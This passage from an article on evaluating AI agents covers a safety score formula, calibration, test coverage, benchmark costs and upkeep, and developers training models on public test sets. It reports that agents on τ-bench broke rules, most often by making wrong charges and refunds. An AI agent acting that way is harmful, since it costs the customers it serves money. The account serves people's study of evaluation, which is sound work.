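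The paraphrases were also not always equivalent to the original questions. One GAIA question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One of its rewordings mentions Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the city. Gains on items made easier in this way can offset real losses on others.

Safety is harder still to put into one number. Rabanser and colleagues calculate it as

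safety = 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations

An agent that commits a violation of medium severity (0.5) in 4% of tasks gets a safety score of 0.98, the same as one that commits a violation of the highest severity (1.0) in 2% of tasks. The researchers therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score, where averaging would hide rare, severe violations. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. The newest models broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare.

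Recent models' stated confidence matched their success rates more closely than older models' did, but on GAIA it was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

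Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and they did not test deliberate attacks. They also list how to define test coverage for agents as an open problem, because there are far too many possible combinations of requests, tool calls and environment states to count. One suggestion is to count known kinds of failure instead. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) would add two qualities to the four groups: whether an agent's mistakes can be undone, and whether people can keep control of it. It also warns that agents' ranking can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the choice of judge.

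### Computing, upkeep and training to the test

Every kind of coverage adds runs to every task. In the agent study, each task needed five ordinary runs, five paraphrases, a version with tool failures and a version with altered formats. If the last two versions ran only once each, every task would take 12 runs instead of one, or about 2,300 runs per model across all tasks.

HELM required 4,939 runs and 12.2 billion tokens. Running the commercial models cost $38,001, and the open models took about 19,500 GPU hours. Brittlebench took more than 1,800 runs, with an estimated 300 GPU hours for the open models. It needed less computing partly because most of its questions need only a letter as the answer, so a suite that covered long answers and agents would need much more.

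Test suites need continual upkeep because models and tools change, and altered items need fresh checks whenever someone adds a language or a task. Liang and colleagues planned HELM as a "living benchmark" with continuous updates, while ExplainaBoard's code has not changed since 2023. Rabanser and colleagues want testers to generate new tasks and repeat their tests regularly, since a reliable agent may become unreliable when a database or a web service changes. That would make results more relevant to current use but harder to compare from one year to the next.

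Once a suite is published, developers can also train on it, even if it covers many tasks. For the 2025 study *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, researchers built "cheating" models by training them on the public test sets of all ten scenarios in HELM-lite, a smaller version of HELM.

Fresh items prevent a model from reciting stored answers, but a developer can still train it on the kinds of change a suite makes. TextFlint produces altered training data for this purpose. Such training is a sensible way to fix a known weakness, but afterwards the same changes reveal less about undiscovered weaknesses. The CheckList experiments suggest keeping whole groups of tests out of training and reporting the results on those separately. Outsiders can verify that the tests were kept out only if they know what a company trained on. An independent tester could instead keep some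 kinds of change secret, but other researchers couldn't then check the altered items for mistakes.
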